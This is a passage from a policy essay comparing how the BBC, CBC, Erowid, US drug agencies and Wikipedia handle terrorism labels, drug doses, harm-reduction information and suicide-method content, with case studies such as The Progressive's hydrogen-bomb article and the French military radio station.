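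The BBC's guidelines listed the supposedly neutral "militant" as a suitable term, but within days the BBC stopped using it as the default for Hamas, saying that it had become a less accurate description, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *BBC boss told of Jewish community’s outrage over Hamas language*. The Board of Deputies of British Jews' *Board of Deputies meets BBC Director General Tim Davie* records the board's outrage that the BBC still refused to use the word "terrorist".

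The rule still stands. In September 2025 the BBC's complaints unit ruled against a presenter who had called Hamas a "terror group" on air (JNS, *‘BBC’ censures presenter for calling Hamas a ‘terror group’*). On 2 December 2026 the BBC appointed Jonathan Stephens, a former senior civil servant, to chair an independent review of its coverage of the Israel-Gaza conflict up to October 2025. *BBC Moves Forward With Long-Delayed Review of Israel-Gaza Coverage* (Katz, 2026) reports accusations of bias from both sides.

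Canada's public broadcaster, CBC, had a similar rule requiring its journalists to attribute the word "terrorism". In August 2026, ahead of the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and Canadian politicians criticised CBC for not calling them terrorism in its own voice. CBC then dropped the requirement for those attacks but kept it for new ones, according to a Canadian Press report carried by CJME. It had defended the old rule as consistent, since neutral language meant it didn't call one bombing terrorism and another just a bombing. The exception makes the policy less consistent, because the same passage of CBC's language guide also covered the 2005 London bombings, and CBC would now have to explain why they should be treated differently. There is still a reasonable case for treating old and new attacks differently, because reporters on the day often don't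 know the motive, whereas courts and inquiries may since have established it.

SAVE suggests replacing "suicide bomber" with "terrorist", because such attackers intend to murder other people. A BBC journalist who followed that advice would break the house rule.

The rule that reporters should attribute the word "terrorist" to a source is among the easiest norms for covering attacks to check in a single document, since a rater only has to find the word and see who is using it. But the rule exists to keep reporting impartial, and the contagion studies give no reason to think that the label affects the number of attacks. A scorer that marked pages down for not condemning their subject would penalize a harmless BBC report that calls the killers "gunmen", even if the report plainly describes how they murdered families in their homes.

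## Harm-reduction writing about drugs

Harm reduction means lowering the damage done by a risky activity without requiring people to stop it. While the guidelines on suicide and terrorism mostly protect people by telling writers what to leave out, publishers of harm-reduction material about drugs try to protect people by including more information. They reason that some readers will take drugs whatever anyone writes, and that fewer of them will be hurt if they know what a drug does, how long it lasts, what it reacts badly with and how much is dangerous.

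That reasoning depends on the factual claims that readers would have taken the drug anyway and that the information changes how they take it. Critics dispute the first claim, and the evidence for the second is fairly limited.

### How Erowid edits

Erowid is a non-profit online library about psychoactive drugs. A couple who go by the names Earth and Fire Erowid started it in 1995. Much of its collection consists of experience reports, which are people's accounts of what happened when they took a drug. By November 2015 Erowid had received more than 100,000 reports and published more than 24,000. Researchers use them as data. *Glowing Experience or Bad Trip* (Mooseder, Malik and colleagues, 2022), which has two authors who work for Erowid, draws on over 36,000 reports to study characteristic experiences with drugs, including addiction.

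According to Erowid's *Experience Report Reviewing* (2002), a trained reviewer either publishes or declines each report, and a second reviewer has to confirm the decision. By October 2002, the site had published 4,527 of the 10,719 reports reviewed. Reviewers decline reports that seem invented, are unreadable, don't make clear which drug the writer took, or describe an evening out rather than the drug's effects. None of these reasons concerns the writer's attitude to drugs. One reviewer was disheartened that so many people described destructive use as wonderful recreation, and found it hard to stay unbiased about those reports. Some of the reports Erowid publishes therefore celebrate harmful behaviour, and the site keeps them for the information they contain.

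Erowid's reviewers leave most spelling mistakes alone, because a writer's style helps readers judge how far to trust the report. But they change statements about what a drug does to "you" into what it did to "me", and they rewrite lectures about what first-time users should always do as lessons the writer learned, because Erowid wants people to report their own experience without telling others what to do. For legal reasons, Erowid also trains its volunteers not to give individuals specific advice that could help them commit a crime, and it admits that this limits the safety recommendations it can make.

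Changing "you" to "me" alters a report's framing but keeps its actionable detail, including any dose the writer gave. Erowid's page for contributors asks for dosage and timing, any medicines the writer was taking, and any problems that followed. A rubric that checks for instructions would probably treat the edited report more leniently than the original, although a reader could copy either one. The edit can also weaken a useful warning, since "always have somebody with you" becomes one person's opinion.

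Critics have called the site pro-drug and said it sends mixed messages. Its founders reply in Erowid and Erowid (2004), *Hey It's a Library!*, that a library for adults should contain mixed messages. They publish accounts of bad experiences, dangerous interactions and deaths alongside good experiences, and they link to hundreds of sites that oppose drug use. They argue that drug users would distrust a source with only one message, and that not discouraging drug use is very different from encouraging it. On this last point they differ from SAVE, which advises describing a mass shooting as illegal and harmful. A lecture may drive away drug users, who are the people most likely to need the page's warnings.

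Erowid also refuses paid advertising and sponsored links on its main site, because companies that sell a substance tend to describe it more favourably than independent sources. This is sensible, since writers with no product to sell at least lack the motive behind the advertisement for cannabis sweets in Stranisci and colleagues' sample.

The weakest part of Erowid's method is its sourcing. Its information on amounts of uncommon illicit drugs comes mainly from people who have taken them. Since people who died can't report what they took, the amounts described may look safer than they are. Editors try to verify accounts of death or serious injury, according to Erowid's *Details about Providing an Email Address*, but very few contributors leave an address. The founders admit that the site contains many errors. It also archives a joke recipe, which a classifier could mistake for real instructions.

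Developers who want these reports for a pretraining corpus also need Erowid's written consent, which its terms require before anyone feeds the reports into any AI system.

### Drug checking and drug alerts

Printed information about a drug helps only if the buyer has that drug. In an illegal market, buyers often don't know what they have. Sisk (2026) reports in *‘A Hard Time’ as Federal Cuts Hobble Efforts To Stop Overdoses* that front-line workers now commonly find fentanyl, methamphetamine or very potent synthetic drugs where nobody expected them. Drug-checking services analyse a small sample and explain the result to the person who brought it, usually with advice on reducing the risk. These services have existed for over 50 years and operate in more than 20 countries, according to *Psychological and socio-structural determinants of intentions to use drug checking services*.

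A well-reported test result states its limits. In Erowid's *"Intractable Byproduct" in 5-MeO-DMT Samples*, chemists describe an unknown substance in two samples sold as the same drug. One expert and an outside expert proposed slightly different identities for it, and the published answer is labelled "our current opinion". A fentanyl test strip has a simpler limit. It shows whether fentanyl is present but not how much.

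Health departments and drug checking services also publish alerts about dangerous batches. An alert needs to include what chemists found, where the drug was circulating and what to do if someone collapses. Details such as a tablet's colour or the name dealers use for it let readers recognise the danger, though a cautious editor might cut them. Calling the batch exceptionally strong is riskier, because some readers may take that as a recommendation.

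### What people do with a result

Much of the research on drug checking consists of surveys in which people say what they did or would do. *Harm reduction behaviours and harm experiences of people who use 3,4-methylenedioxymethamphetamine (MDMA)* includes responses from 246 people who had used a New Zealand checking service. Of these, 95.9 per cent said they had learned about harm reduction there, but only 53.3 per cent said they had changed how they took drugs. Of the 115 who had not, 88.7 per cent said the main reason was that their drug use was already safe. We can't tell from the survey whether they were right or overconfident.

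People who visit such services may also be unusually careful already. Two-thirds of these visitors had used a chemical test kit, compared with 35.7 per cent of people who knew of the service but had never gone. Cautious people may seek out drug checking, or the service may have taught some visitors to use the kits. A survey of visitors can't separate these explanations, but a trial that randomly assigned access to checking could.

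Other surveys cover what people say they would do after an unwelcome result. *Music festival attendees’ illicit drug use, knowledge and practices* describes an Austrian programme in which two-thirds of people said they would not take a drug found to contain something unexpected and would warn their friends. In an Australian study, three-quarters of regular ecstasy users said they would avoid a pill containing unknown substances. Among the paper's own festival respondents, between 12.6 and 38.9 per cent, depending on the substance, did not know whether they would still take the drug. Presumably, some people who intend to throw a pill away will take it once they are at the party.

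Newer studies have not settled how drug checking affects behaviour. In *Discordant Drug Checking Results and Risk Reduction Behaviours*, Tobias, Del Amo and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as "sparsely evaluated". Their French study surveyed people at a single point in time, as did Tobias, Grant and colleagues' *Risk reduction behaviours following the detection of unexpected drugs* (2026). In Scotland, researchers interviewed 43 professionals, drug users and relatives for *It would really support the wider harm reduction agenda across the board*. The interviewees expected drug checking to benefit even people who never visit a service, because its results can reach other users, people who sell drugs and those who monitor the market. Surveys of visitors would miss those benefits.

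The evidence makes it plausible that some people act more safely when they get specific information about a pill they have. It doesn't show how many injuries the information prevents, and we can conclude even less from it about general written advice, which people read without a chemist to explain it.

### The conflict over quantities

WHO wants suicide reports to omit quantities, while Erowid asks its contributors to include them. Both aim to prevent deaths, and both can be right because they expect different readers to use the quantities differently.

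| Text | Reader the writer has in mind | Likely use of a quantity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News report of a suicide | The general public, including a few people in crisis | None for most readers; a means of self-harm for a few |
| Harm-reduction page | An adult who has decided to take the drug | A limit to stay below |
| Leaflet in a medicine box | A patient | A limit, and a guide to treatment |
| News report of an accidental drug death | The general public, including some drug users | Little, unless the amount was surprisingly small |

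If a harm-reduction page omits amounts, its readers have to guess, and a wrong guess can be fatal. A news report of a suicide, by contrast, loses almost nothing when an editor cuts the amount taken. A rubric that penalized every quantity would also mark down medicine leaflets, which are widely accepted even though they list doses for a product the reader already has at home.

Writers of harm-reduction pages can't choose their readers. A dose limit printed to protect a cautious user also tells a person in crisis how much is dangerous. Even after an overdose, investigators can't always tell whether it was intentional, and the American figures in CIDRAP's *Public Health Alerts* combine accidental overdoses with those of undetermined intent. Wikipedia, which anyone can read for any reason, generally leaves doses out of its drug articles.

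A writer can reduce the conflict somewhat. Advice about what to avoid mixing, how long to wait before concluding that a drug has had no effect, and when to call an ambulance helps a drug user and is of little use to somebody who wants to die. But it doesn't replace information about dose. When a drug's usual dose is close to a dangerous one, the dose may be both the most important safety information on the page and the most dangerous. The case for printing it is strongest where most readers already use the drug and weakest on a front page.

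It can be unclear which of the two sets of rules applies to a news report of a drug death. If a student dies after taking a contaminated tablet, a reporter can help other people by describing the tablet. If an inquest later finds that the student intended to die, WHO's advice applies to the same facts. The reporter may not know the student's intent when writing the story, so the safest report would describe the contamination and leave out how much the student took.

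### The worry about normalisation

Opponents of harm reduction argue that handing out test strips and similar supplies enables drug use and draws attention away from abstinence-based recovery. Practical writing about drugs is open to the same objection. A page that calmly explains how to take a drug more safely may make taking it seem ordinary, and may lead a curious reader to start.

Erowid has printed complaints of this kind from parents. In the letters column of Erowid (2008), one parent believes their 17-year-old son is using the site to get higher on his prescribed medication, and another blames it for an experiment that almost killed a 16-year-old. Both teenagers were younger than the site's intended readers. The same page carries letters from people who credit Erowid with saving their lives. One volunteer first read the reports partly for entertainment, as a youngster drifting into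 danger, and later came to rely on the rest of the site.

A reader quoted in Erowid (2016) is harder to classify. This person already wanted to try drugs, and thanks the site for teaching safety and "the correct dosage", but also for helping to decide which drugs to take. The information may have made the reader's drug use safer, but it also influenced which drugs they took. These letters are not good evidence about readers in general, because people with strong feelings wrote them and an editor chose which to include.

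Harm-reduction workers have some evidence against the claim that drug-checking services encourage existing users to take more. *Drug Checking*, an evaluation of Zurich's services, found no increase over the years in how often visitors took most party drugs or in how many they combined. It also cites an earlier study in which information from such a service led ecstasy users to cut down. But the Zurich data describe people who came for a check, so they can't show whether the service's existence persuaded others to start.

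Harm reduction can be worthwhile even if it causes some normalisation. The number of injuries is roughly the number of users multiplied by the risk to each. If 1,000 people take a drug and 2 per cent are seriously injured, there are 20 injuries. Information that halves the risk reduces that to 10, and it would have to attract another 1,000 users, each facing the lower risk, to cancel the benefit. If the information cuts the risk by only a tenth, a rise of about 11 per cent in users would cancel the benefit. This calculation leaves out addiction and deliberate self-harm, but it shows why both sides need to know how much the information lowers the risk and how many people it persuades to start, neither of which the surveys provide.

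### Journalism's rules on addiction

Reporters who cover addiction have different norms, mostly about how a story portrays people. The Associated Press stylebook, which many American newsrooms follow, tells reporters not to use "addict" as a noun and to prefer phrases such as "people with heroin addiction", which editors call person-first language. Reporting on Addiction, a project that trains journalists, gives similar advice and discourages pictures of drugs and needles, which can provoke cravings in people who are trying to stop.

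Zwick, Appleseth and Arndt (2020), in *Stigma*, argue that words can either promote or reduce the stigma of addiction, and that this stigma harms treatment. They cite a 2010 experiment by Kelly and Westerhoff in which more than 500 mental-health clinicians read a short description of a patient. The description was randomly assigned to call the patient either a "substance abuser" or someone with a substance use disorder. Clinicians who read "substance abuser" were more inclined to hold the patient responsible and to favour punishment.

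Random assignment makes it likely that the wording caused the difference. But one phrase both labels the person by the condition and contains the word "abuse", and the experiment can't show which of these mattered. The experiment also measured opinions about an imaginary patient, not how clinicians treat real ones.

How a text portrays people with addiction may matter more than its vocabulary. *The effectiveness of interventions for reducing stigma related to substance use disorders* covers a randomised trial in which members of the public read leaflets that portrayed people with addiction positively. Stigmatising attitudes fell by 1.50 standard deviations for heroin dependence and 1.25 for alcohol dependence. An effect of 1.50 would mean that the average leaflet reader held less stigmatising attitudes than about 93 per cent of the comparison group, which is implausibly large for a leaflet.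 Some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to hear. By contrast, plain factsheets about alcoholism made no detectable difference to attitudes in another study in the same review, but that study was not randomised, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Even a sympathetic article can easily break the norm on images. A photograph above Sisk's report on test strips shows the strips beside a small bag of powder, which a text-only classifier would not detect.

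Reporters also face the myth that touching fentanyl can cause an overdose. Two American associations of toxicologists rejected it in 2017, concluding that brief skin contact is very unlikely to poison anyone. The myth can do harm if it makes a bystander afraid to help someone who has stopped breathing. WHO advises reporters to leave out myths about suicide, even to correct them. That advice would be harder to follow here when a police force has announced that an officer overdosed by touching a powder, because the claim is already news and repeating it without a correction spreads the myth.

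### The change in American policy

The US federal government has been withdrawing support from harm reduction since July 2025, when President Trump signed an executive order against funding efforts that "only facilitate illegal drug use". SAMHSA, the main federal agency for addiction and mental health, then wrote to the organisations it funds, rejecting "harm reduction" as a poorly defined, ideological concept (SAMHSA, 2025). It continued to pay for fentanyl test strips and naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, but not for pipes or syringes. The Network for Public Health Law points out that those limits were not new.

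Since 24 April 2026, new guidance from SAMHSA (2026) has barred the use of federal health department money to buy test strips "intended for use by people using drugs". Police, ambulance crews and health workers may still use them in their normal duties. The strip and its instructions are the same in either case, and the rule depends on who will read the result. The guidance letter uses the person-first language that stylebooks recommend, "people using drugs", while withdrawing a safety tool from those people.

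Other parts of the government disagreed. On 4 May the White House published a drug strategy that explicitly supported test strips (Bloomberg Government, *Lawmakers Urge Agency to Reverse Prohibition on Drug Test Strips*). House members noted in a letter published by Rep. Jimmy Panetta's office (2026) that Congress had repeatedly funded the strips with bipartisan support. Senators added in a letter from Sen. Ed Markey's office that the strips are legal under federal law and in most states. Nabarun Dasgupta, who directs an opioid research lab at the University of North Carolina, calls the ban "a win for the cartels" in Green's *How the Trump White House works against itself* (2026). He argues that users will find it harder to identify impure drugs and complain to dealers.

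The ban was still affecting services in November. Sisk describes a small volunteer group in North Carolina that used to receive a little over $15,000 a year from SAMHSA. Its 81-year-old director now pays for the work partly out of her Social Security.

The restrictions may also extend to what funded organisations write. According to Matter News' *The problem with the CDC prohibiting ‘never use alone’*, officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) reportedly told recipients of overdose-prevention money that they might no longer be allowed to promote the message "never use alone". SAMHSA's April letter also cut off funding for hotlines whose operators stay on the phone with people while they take drugs, on the grounds that these services mainly facilitate drug use. Supporters see the calls as a way to get help to someone who stops breathing.

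CDC researchers found that 76 per cent of nearly 192,000 people who died of overdoses between 2022 and 2024 were alone at the time. That figure can't show how much using drugs alone increases the risk, because it includes no one who survived. But people who have lost consciousness can't give themselves naloxone, so the advice not to use drugs alone is sound even without an exact estimate of the risk.

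## Wikipedia's rules on weapons, drugs and suicide methods

Wikipedia's volunteer editors write for anyone, whereas Erowid's editors write mainly for adults who have decided to take a drug, and WHO wrote its guide with vulnerable readers in mind. A student, a nurse, a novelist and a would-be poisoner may all read the same Wikipedia article, and the editors can't tell them apart. Wikipedia's rules are about what belongs in an encyclopedia, and they mostly don't consider what a reader might do with the information.

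No single page of rules governs dangerous subjects on the English-language Wikipedia. Editors apply several general rules together.

| Rule | Status | Effect on a dangerous subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not censored | Policy | Causing offence is not enough reason to remove something |
| Not a manual | Policy | Articles may describe how people do something but not instruct the reader |
| Neutral point of view | Policy | Articles take no side and give each view its due weight, meaning its prominence in reliable sources |
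| No original research | Policy | Articles contain only what reliable sources have already published |
| Medical sourcing | Guideline | Claims about health rest on reviews of the research rather than single studies |
| Medical style guide | Guideline | Articles leave out most doses and sensational detail about suicide |
| No disclaimers | Guideline | Articles carry no warnings about their content |

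According to Wikipedia's list of policies and guidelines, a policy is a standard that all users should normally follow, while editors should apply a guideline with common sense. The advice specifically about suicide and doses is in a guideline, so it carries less weight in an argument than the policies on censorship and manuals.

### Offence, neutrality and danger

The April 2024 version of Wikipedia's policy "What Wikipedia is not" allows articles that will badly offend some people. Editors remove content that breaks another Wikipedia policy or the law of the United States, where the site is hosted. For other content, they are supposed to consider whether a passage or picture suits the topic.

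The "not censored" part of the policy is about offence and doesn't discuss text that might get somebody hurt. It ends with a 1961 remark by Clark Kerr, president of the University of California, that a university's job was "making students safe for ideas". Kerr was defending the free expression of views. A student who hears a repugnant opinion may learn how to answer it, but it is harder to see what a list of quantities would teach anyone to resist.

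Wikipedia's definition of neutrality has changed since the site began. Larry Sanger, a co-founder who now criticises the site, quotes a 2002 draft of the policy under which an article should not "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The present policy asks editors to represent the significant views in reliable sources in proportion to their prominence. An article that treated suicide as something to prevent would arguably have been taking a side under the old wording, but under the present policy it can reflect the view of nearly all medical sources.

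Wikipedia's rules on sources, which editors wrote for accuracy, also affect how dangerous its articles are. Erowid relies on drug users' reports, which Wikipedia's editors would not accept as evidence of what a drug does. Wikipedia's articles therefore contain less folklore about safe doses and less of the practical knowledge that drug users share.

### Explanation and instruction

The policy distinguishes description from instruction by grammar. An article may describe how people do something, but it may not use the imperative to tell readers to do it. In one of the policy's examples, an order not to give aspirin is replaced with a statement that the World Health Organization advises against it.

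That conversion changes the framing but not the information, much like Erowid's practice of changing "you" to "me". Two invented passages about bread show how little difference this can make.

Yeast feeds on sugars in the dough and gives off gas. The gluten in the flour forms a stretchy network that traps the gas, so the loaf rises.

> Bakers in the valley mix 500 grams of flour with 350 grams of water, 10 grams of salt and a spoonful of dried yeast. They leave the dough in a warm room for three hours and bake it for 40 minutes in a very hot oven.

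Both passages pass the grammatical test because neither contains an imperative, but the second is still a recipe. It gives the amounts, the order of the steps and the times, so a reader could bake a loaf from it. The first explains why bread rises, but a beginner couldn't tell from it how much of each ingredient to use.

Wikipedia's *Manual of Style/Medicine-related articles* uses both tests. It suggests the passive voice for describing a procedure without addressing the reader, which changes only the grammar. It also tells editors not to list all the equipment for an operation, explain how to hold or clean it, or set out a technique step by step. These rules do more to keep an article from working as a manual because they remove information.

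Wikipedia's general policy also limits detail by defining an article as a summary of accepted knowledge rather than "a complete exposition of all possible details". An editor can therefore cut a true, well-sourced detail because a summary doesn't need it. This is probably the most useful rule for dangerous subjects, since the editor doesn't have to prove that the detail is dangerous. But the policy sets no threshold for detail, so a summary of a chemical process for general readers might run to two paragraphs or twenty.

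The distinction between explanation and instruction works well when the hard part of an activity is carrying it out. Most people who understand why an aeroplane flies could not build one. The distinction works badly when the reader has the skill and lacks only the idea, because the explanation then supplies it. It also fails when the dangerous information is a comparison. An article written entirely in the third person, with excellent sources, can compare several methods and help a reader choose between them without giving instructions.

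### Doses

Under the medical style guide, editors may include a drug's price, dose and dose-adjustment schedule only when secondary sources (such as reviews and textbooks) discuss them at length, when the article's discussion needs them, or when the article compares equivalent doses of different drugs.

Wikipedia has one rule for both doses and prices because it is not a drug formulary, a reference book doctors use to look up what to prescribe. The rule also keeps doses from people in crisis and from drug users who want to know at what dose a drug becomes dangerous, though neither group was the reason for it.

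The exceptions therefore don't separate dangerous doses from safe ones very well. If a dose of a common drug has become notorious because it harms people, reviewers will have written about it at length, and the first exception applies. A safe dose of the same drug may get no such discussion and be left out. An editor could still cut the notorious dose as unnecessary to a summary, but the dose rule alone doesn't require it.

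### Where Wikipedia and WHO agree

The July 2025 version of Wikipedia's medical style guide has a section on suicide and self-harm, much of which closely resembles WHO guidance.

| Matter | WHO's guide for journalists | Wikipedia's medical style guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detail of the act | Avoid describing the method whenever possible | No detailed descriptions or step-by-step instructions; when unsure, leave it out |
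| Causes | Do not reduce them to one factor | The same |
| Suicide as a solution | Do not present it that way | The same |
| Suicide notes | Do not report the details | Leave them out |
| "Committed suicide" | Use "died by suicide" | Not banned, but the guide lists alternatives |
| Effect on other people | In a celebrity's case, cover the effect of the loss | Comments on how people reacted are sensational |
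| Where to get help | Say so | Give no advice; do not link to support groups or local charities |
| Stories of coping | Tell them | Avoid undue attention to individual successes; do not link to survivors' stories |

The first four rows are nearly identical, but the reasons differ. WHO wants to prevent imitation, while Wikipedia's guide mostly rejects such writing as unencyclopaedic. The guide cites safety directly only once, when it calls presenting suicide as a solution "extremely dangerous" as well as bad style.

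The two sets of rules conflict in the last two rows. The style guide lists emphasising or playing down facts so that people will make the "right" choice as a sign that an editor is writing for patients rather than general readers. WHO's advice to tell recovery stories is a deliberate choice of emphasis, so a Wikipedia editor who followed it would break the house style, however good the evidence from the trials.

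### Should the article on suicide methods exist?

English Wikipedia has had an article about suicide methods for more than 20 years, and by July 2006 people had already tried twice to have it deleted. In *Talk:Suicide methods/Archive 3* (2006), an editor called JRM argues that the article records documented ways people have died and doesn't suggest them. JRM adds that editors should remove any "helpful" hints about making an attempt succeed, because Wikipedia is not a how-to guide. Another participant asks what knowledge anyone gains from such a list.

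JRM's test is better than the grammatical one because it judges a detail by its purpose. A sentence about how common a method is in different countries helps people who study prevention, while an equally descriptive sentence about what makes an attempt fail may mainly help someone avoid failing.

The article's defenders can also point to Wikipedia's usual test for whether a subject deserves an article, which is whether independent, reliable sources cover it in depth. Researchers have written a great deal about suicide methods, partly because making a method harder to obtain can prevent deaths. If Wikipedia deleted the article, some of its readers would go to websites that encourage suicide.

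Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, set out the case against the article's content for a conference in *Best Practices for Responsible and Reliable Content about Suicide* (SPoore, SLaPorte and SSiy, 2019; the names are usernames). They report that the article was getting about 10,000 views a day. They also report that leading suicide-prevention organisations in North America and the UK had found some material on Wikimedia sites so far from best practice that it seemed to enable people who wanted to harm themselves.

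Ten thousand views a day is more than 3.6 million a year, but nobody knows how many of those readers were at risk. SPoore and colleagues say that many people who want to hurt themselves come to Wikipedia to study the topic, which is plausible, but they give no figure.

Research on the news doesn't settle the matter either. The 30 per cent rise in suicides by a reported method followed news of celebrities' deaths, which reached millions of people who hadn't looked for it, and some of them may have identified with the person who died. An encyclopedia article about a method has no such person in it, which removes one route to imitation. But people usually have to search for the article, and those who do are probably more likely to be at risk than people who happen to open a newspaper, so each reader may be more likely to come to harm.

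The most persuasive argument from SPoore and colleagues is about due weight, one of Wikipedia's own standards. They compare the site's material with the way almost all reliable sources present self-harm, and suggest that Wikipedia was departing from those sources rather than presenting the information neutrally. If medical reviews discuss methods in order to prevent deaths, and leave out details that would help someone carry one out, then an article that collects those details from scattered sources gives them more prominence than the reviews do. An editor could remove the details for that reason alone, without appealing to reader safety or deleting the article.

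### A crisis line in the article

WHO recommends that every report on suicide include information on where to find help. The obvious obstacle to this on Wikipedia is the guideline *No disclaimers*, which tells editors to remove notices such as a warning that an article is unsuitable for children. Supporters of the guideline argue that every page already links to general disclaimers, that editors would quarrel endlessly over which articles need a warning, and that warnings on some pages might invite lawsuits over pages without one. Opponents reply that warnings have immediate and frequent benefits, while the lawsuits are hypothetical.

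Read strictly, the guideline doesn't cover a crisis line. It defines a disclaimer as text that repeats one of Wikipedia's five standard disclaimers, on accuracy, objectionable content, legal advice, medical advice and risk. A crisis line's telephone number repeats none of these, so the argument that it would be redundant is wrong.

The medical style guide is a bigger obstacle, because it bars editors from addressing the reader, saying when someone should seek medical help, or linking to support groups and local services. The last rule has a practical reason: people all over the world read the same article, and a British helpline number is useless in Brazil. Crisis lines also raise a neutrality objection, since listing one implies that a reader who is considering suicide should not go through with it. That implication is uncontroversial for most readers but awkward in an article that also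 covers assisted dying, where even the terminology is disputed.

A link to Wikipedia's own list of crisis lines around the world would avoid most of these problems. It is an ordinary internal link to a related article, and it gives no advice and favours no country. Editors would still have to decide where to stop, since someone would soon ask for similar links on articles about eating disorders or heroin. The link still seems worth adding, although no trial has shown how many encyclopedia readers would use one.

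Wikipedia's guideline on responding to threats of harm already links to support for anyone who feels close to self-harm. It also requires editors who see someone threaten suicide or violence to report it to the Wikimedia Foundation's emergency address, even if they think the threat is empty. This procedure doesn't help someone who wants to die but only reads an article, because nobody knows they are there.

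Other language editions of Wikipedia differ in their use of notices. The English no-disclaimers guideline points to a German template for health notices and a category of Italian disclaimers. An encyclopedia can evidently function with such notices, so the English rule is a choice.

### The hydrogen bomb and *The Progressive*

In March 1979 a federal judge barred *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from unclassified publications, interviews and visits to weapons plants, because he believed secrecy was stifling public debate about nuclear arms. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The government also argued that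 scattered, harmless facts could become dangerous once someone put them together.

The judge, Robert Warren, accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, saying "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one faster. In Wikipedia's terms, he blocked an article that he thought was an explanation rather than instructions, because some possible readers had factories and engineers and might lack only the idea.

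In September a newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher with much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. No higher court decided whether the Constitution allowed the ban.

Wikipedia now has a long article on nuclear weapon design that explains the general principles. The rule against manuals keeps it from becoming a construction guide. The ban on original research matters at least as much, because it stops editors from combining facts from several sources, as Morland did, to reach a conclusion that none of the sources states. Editors may still repeat a secret that somebody else has published.

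The ban protects reasonably well against new disclosures, but it doesn't stop editors from repeating published facts or arranging them clearly on one page. That arrangement saves readers a lot of searching and is an encyclopedia's main service. If the government was right that assembling facts is dangerous in itself, Wikipedia's rules permit a good deal of dangerous writing. For the hydrogen bomb this probably matters little by now, since the general principle has been in print for decades and the materials are far harder to obtain than the idea. It could matter more for a weapon that needs only cheap equipment. AI developers who remove weapons knowledge from training data also have to judge what a reader would still need to build the weapon.

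The policy's exception for American law doesn't give editors a clear answer on whether a sentence about bomb design is legal. The Atomic Energy Act is still in force, and the case ended without a ruling on the Act's scope.

### The French radio station

In March 2013 France's domestic intelligence service, then called the DCRI, told the Wikimedia Foundation that an article on French Wikipedia contained classified information. The article was about a military radio station at Pierre-sur-Haute, a mountain in central France. The foundation asked which passages were secret, the service would not say, and the foundation declined to delete the page.

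On 4 April the service summoned Rémi Mathis, who chaired the French Wikimedia association and was a volunteer administrator who could delete pages. Its officers told him to delete the article or face custody and prosecution. He complied and warned his fellow administrators about what had happened. A volunteer in Switzerland soon restored the article, which had more than 120,000 views over one weekend and for a time was the most-read page on French Wikipedia. Volunteers translated it into many languages.

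Much of the article came from a local television documentary made with the French air force's cooperation, so the case for secrecy looked weak. The service might still have had a good reason to worry about a particular sentence, since a documentary can reveal more than it should. But it refused to name the sentence, so editors could not check the source or remove that sentence and keep the rest.

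Under English Wikipedia's policy, other organisations' secrecy rules don't bind the site, because it isn't a member of them, and only American law applies. French Wikipedia writes its own rules, but the foundation, in San Francisco, was still out of the French service's reach, while Mathis was within it in Paris. A policy that recognises only American law can protect a page on an American server, but it may not protect a volunteer who edits that page from another country.

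Both cases suggest that trying to suppress a text draws attention to it, and people often cite them for that reason. But they are a biased sample, because nobody writes about it when an official quietly asks an editor to remove a sentence and the editor agrees. Famous failures therefore can't show how often such requests succeed.

### Two duties to the reader

Editors who omit a fact for a reader's own good have to guess who the reader is. They will guess wrong about most readers of an article on poisons, including a parent who needs to know what a child has swallowed. Volunteers also disagree about drugs, war and assisted dying, and they can write an article together only if they report what the sources contain and don't let what they want for the reader shape the text. Readers who discover that editors have toned down the facts about one danger will also reasonably wonder whether they have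 done the same with others.

WHO's reasoning starts from the few readers for whom a detail could be fatal. Because death is irreversible, even a small chance of harm justifies leaving the detail out, though the journalist will never know whether the omission saved anyone.

Each argument suits its own publication fairly well, because a news report can omit the method and still tell the reader what happened, while an article about methods has to include some of them. Cases between the two are harder, such as a Wikipedia biography of a singer who died by suicide. Omitting the method would harm the biography almost as little as it would a news report, and more of the singer's admirers are likely to read the biography than would read a reference article on methods. WHO's advice should carry more weight in a biography than in an article on pharmacology, and the style guide's instruction to leave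 out a detail when unsure also supports this.

Wikipedia's editors are more cautious about their own project. "What Wikipedia is not", a policy, ends by discouraging people from listing bad ideas in advance. It refers to an essay nicknamed BEANS, after a story about a child who puts beans up their nose only because an adult said not to. The idea that mentioning an act can prompt someone to try it is much like WHO's view of imitation. Editors apply it to vandalism of the encyclopedia but leave it out of the general rules for articles.

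### How editors reach a decision

Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines describes the site's rules as written by the community, partly to resolve conflicts. Someone who objects to a sentence can remove it. If another editor puts it back, the two are expected to discuss it on the article's talk page until they reach a consensus, and they can invite others to join. A proposal to delete a whole article normally stays open for a week. An uninvolved editor, usually an administrator, then judges how well each side's arguments fit policy rather than counting votes, and anyone who thinks the decision was wrong can ask for a review. An elected Arbitration Committee deals with editors' conduct but generally doesn't rule on what an article should contain.

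Outside experts have little formal power on Wikipedia. Petitions organised elsewhere don't count, so a suicide-prevention charity has to send somebody to the talk page to argue like everyone else, perhaps against people with far more time. Participants in the 60-minute conference round table planned by SPoore and colleagues could propose changes but not impose them. These limits make it hard for a government or company to dictate what an article says, but they also mean that a well-evidenced safety concern can lose to a few persistent editors.

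Wikipedia's rules are deliberately loose. Editors may ignore any rule that prevents them from improving the encyclopedia, and the written policies are meant to record existing consensus. Editors can therefore treat two equally dangerous subjects differently, depending on who joins each article's discussion.

Nobody seems to have measured how often that happens with dangerous subjects. Complaints from prevention organisations show that some pages fell short of outside guidance, but not how many, or whether those pages also broke Wikipedia's own rules. A study would be fairly easy to run. To test the rule as written, researchers could take a random sample of drug articles, record every dose, and have two people judge whether one of the three exceptions applies. They could also study how much depends on someone noticing a problem, by asking specialists to mark details in weapons articles that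 go beyond explanation, then checking the talk pages to see whether editors had ever discussed them.

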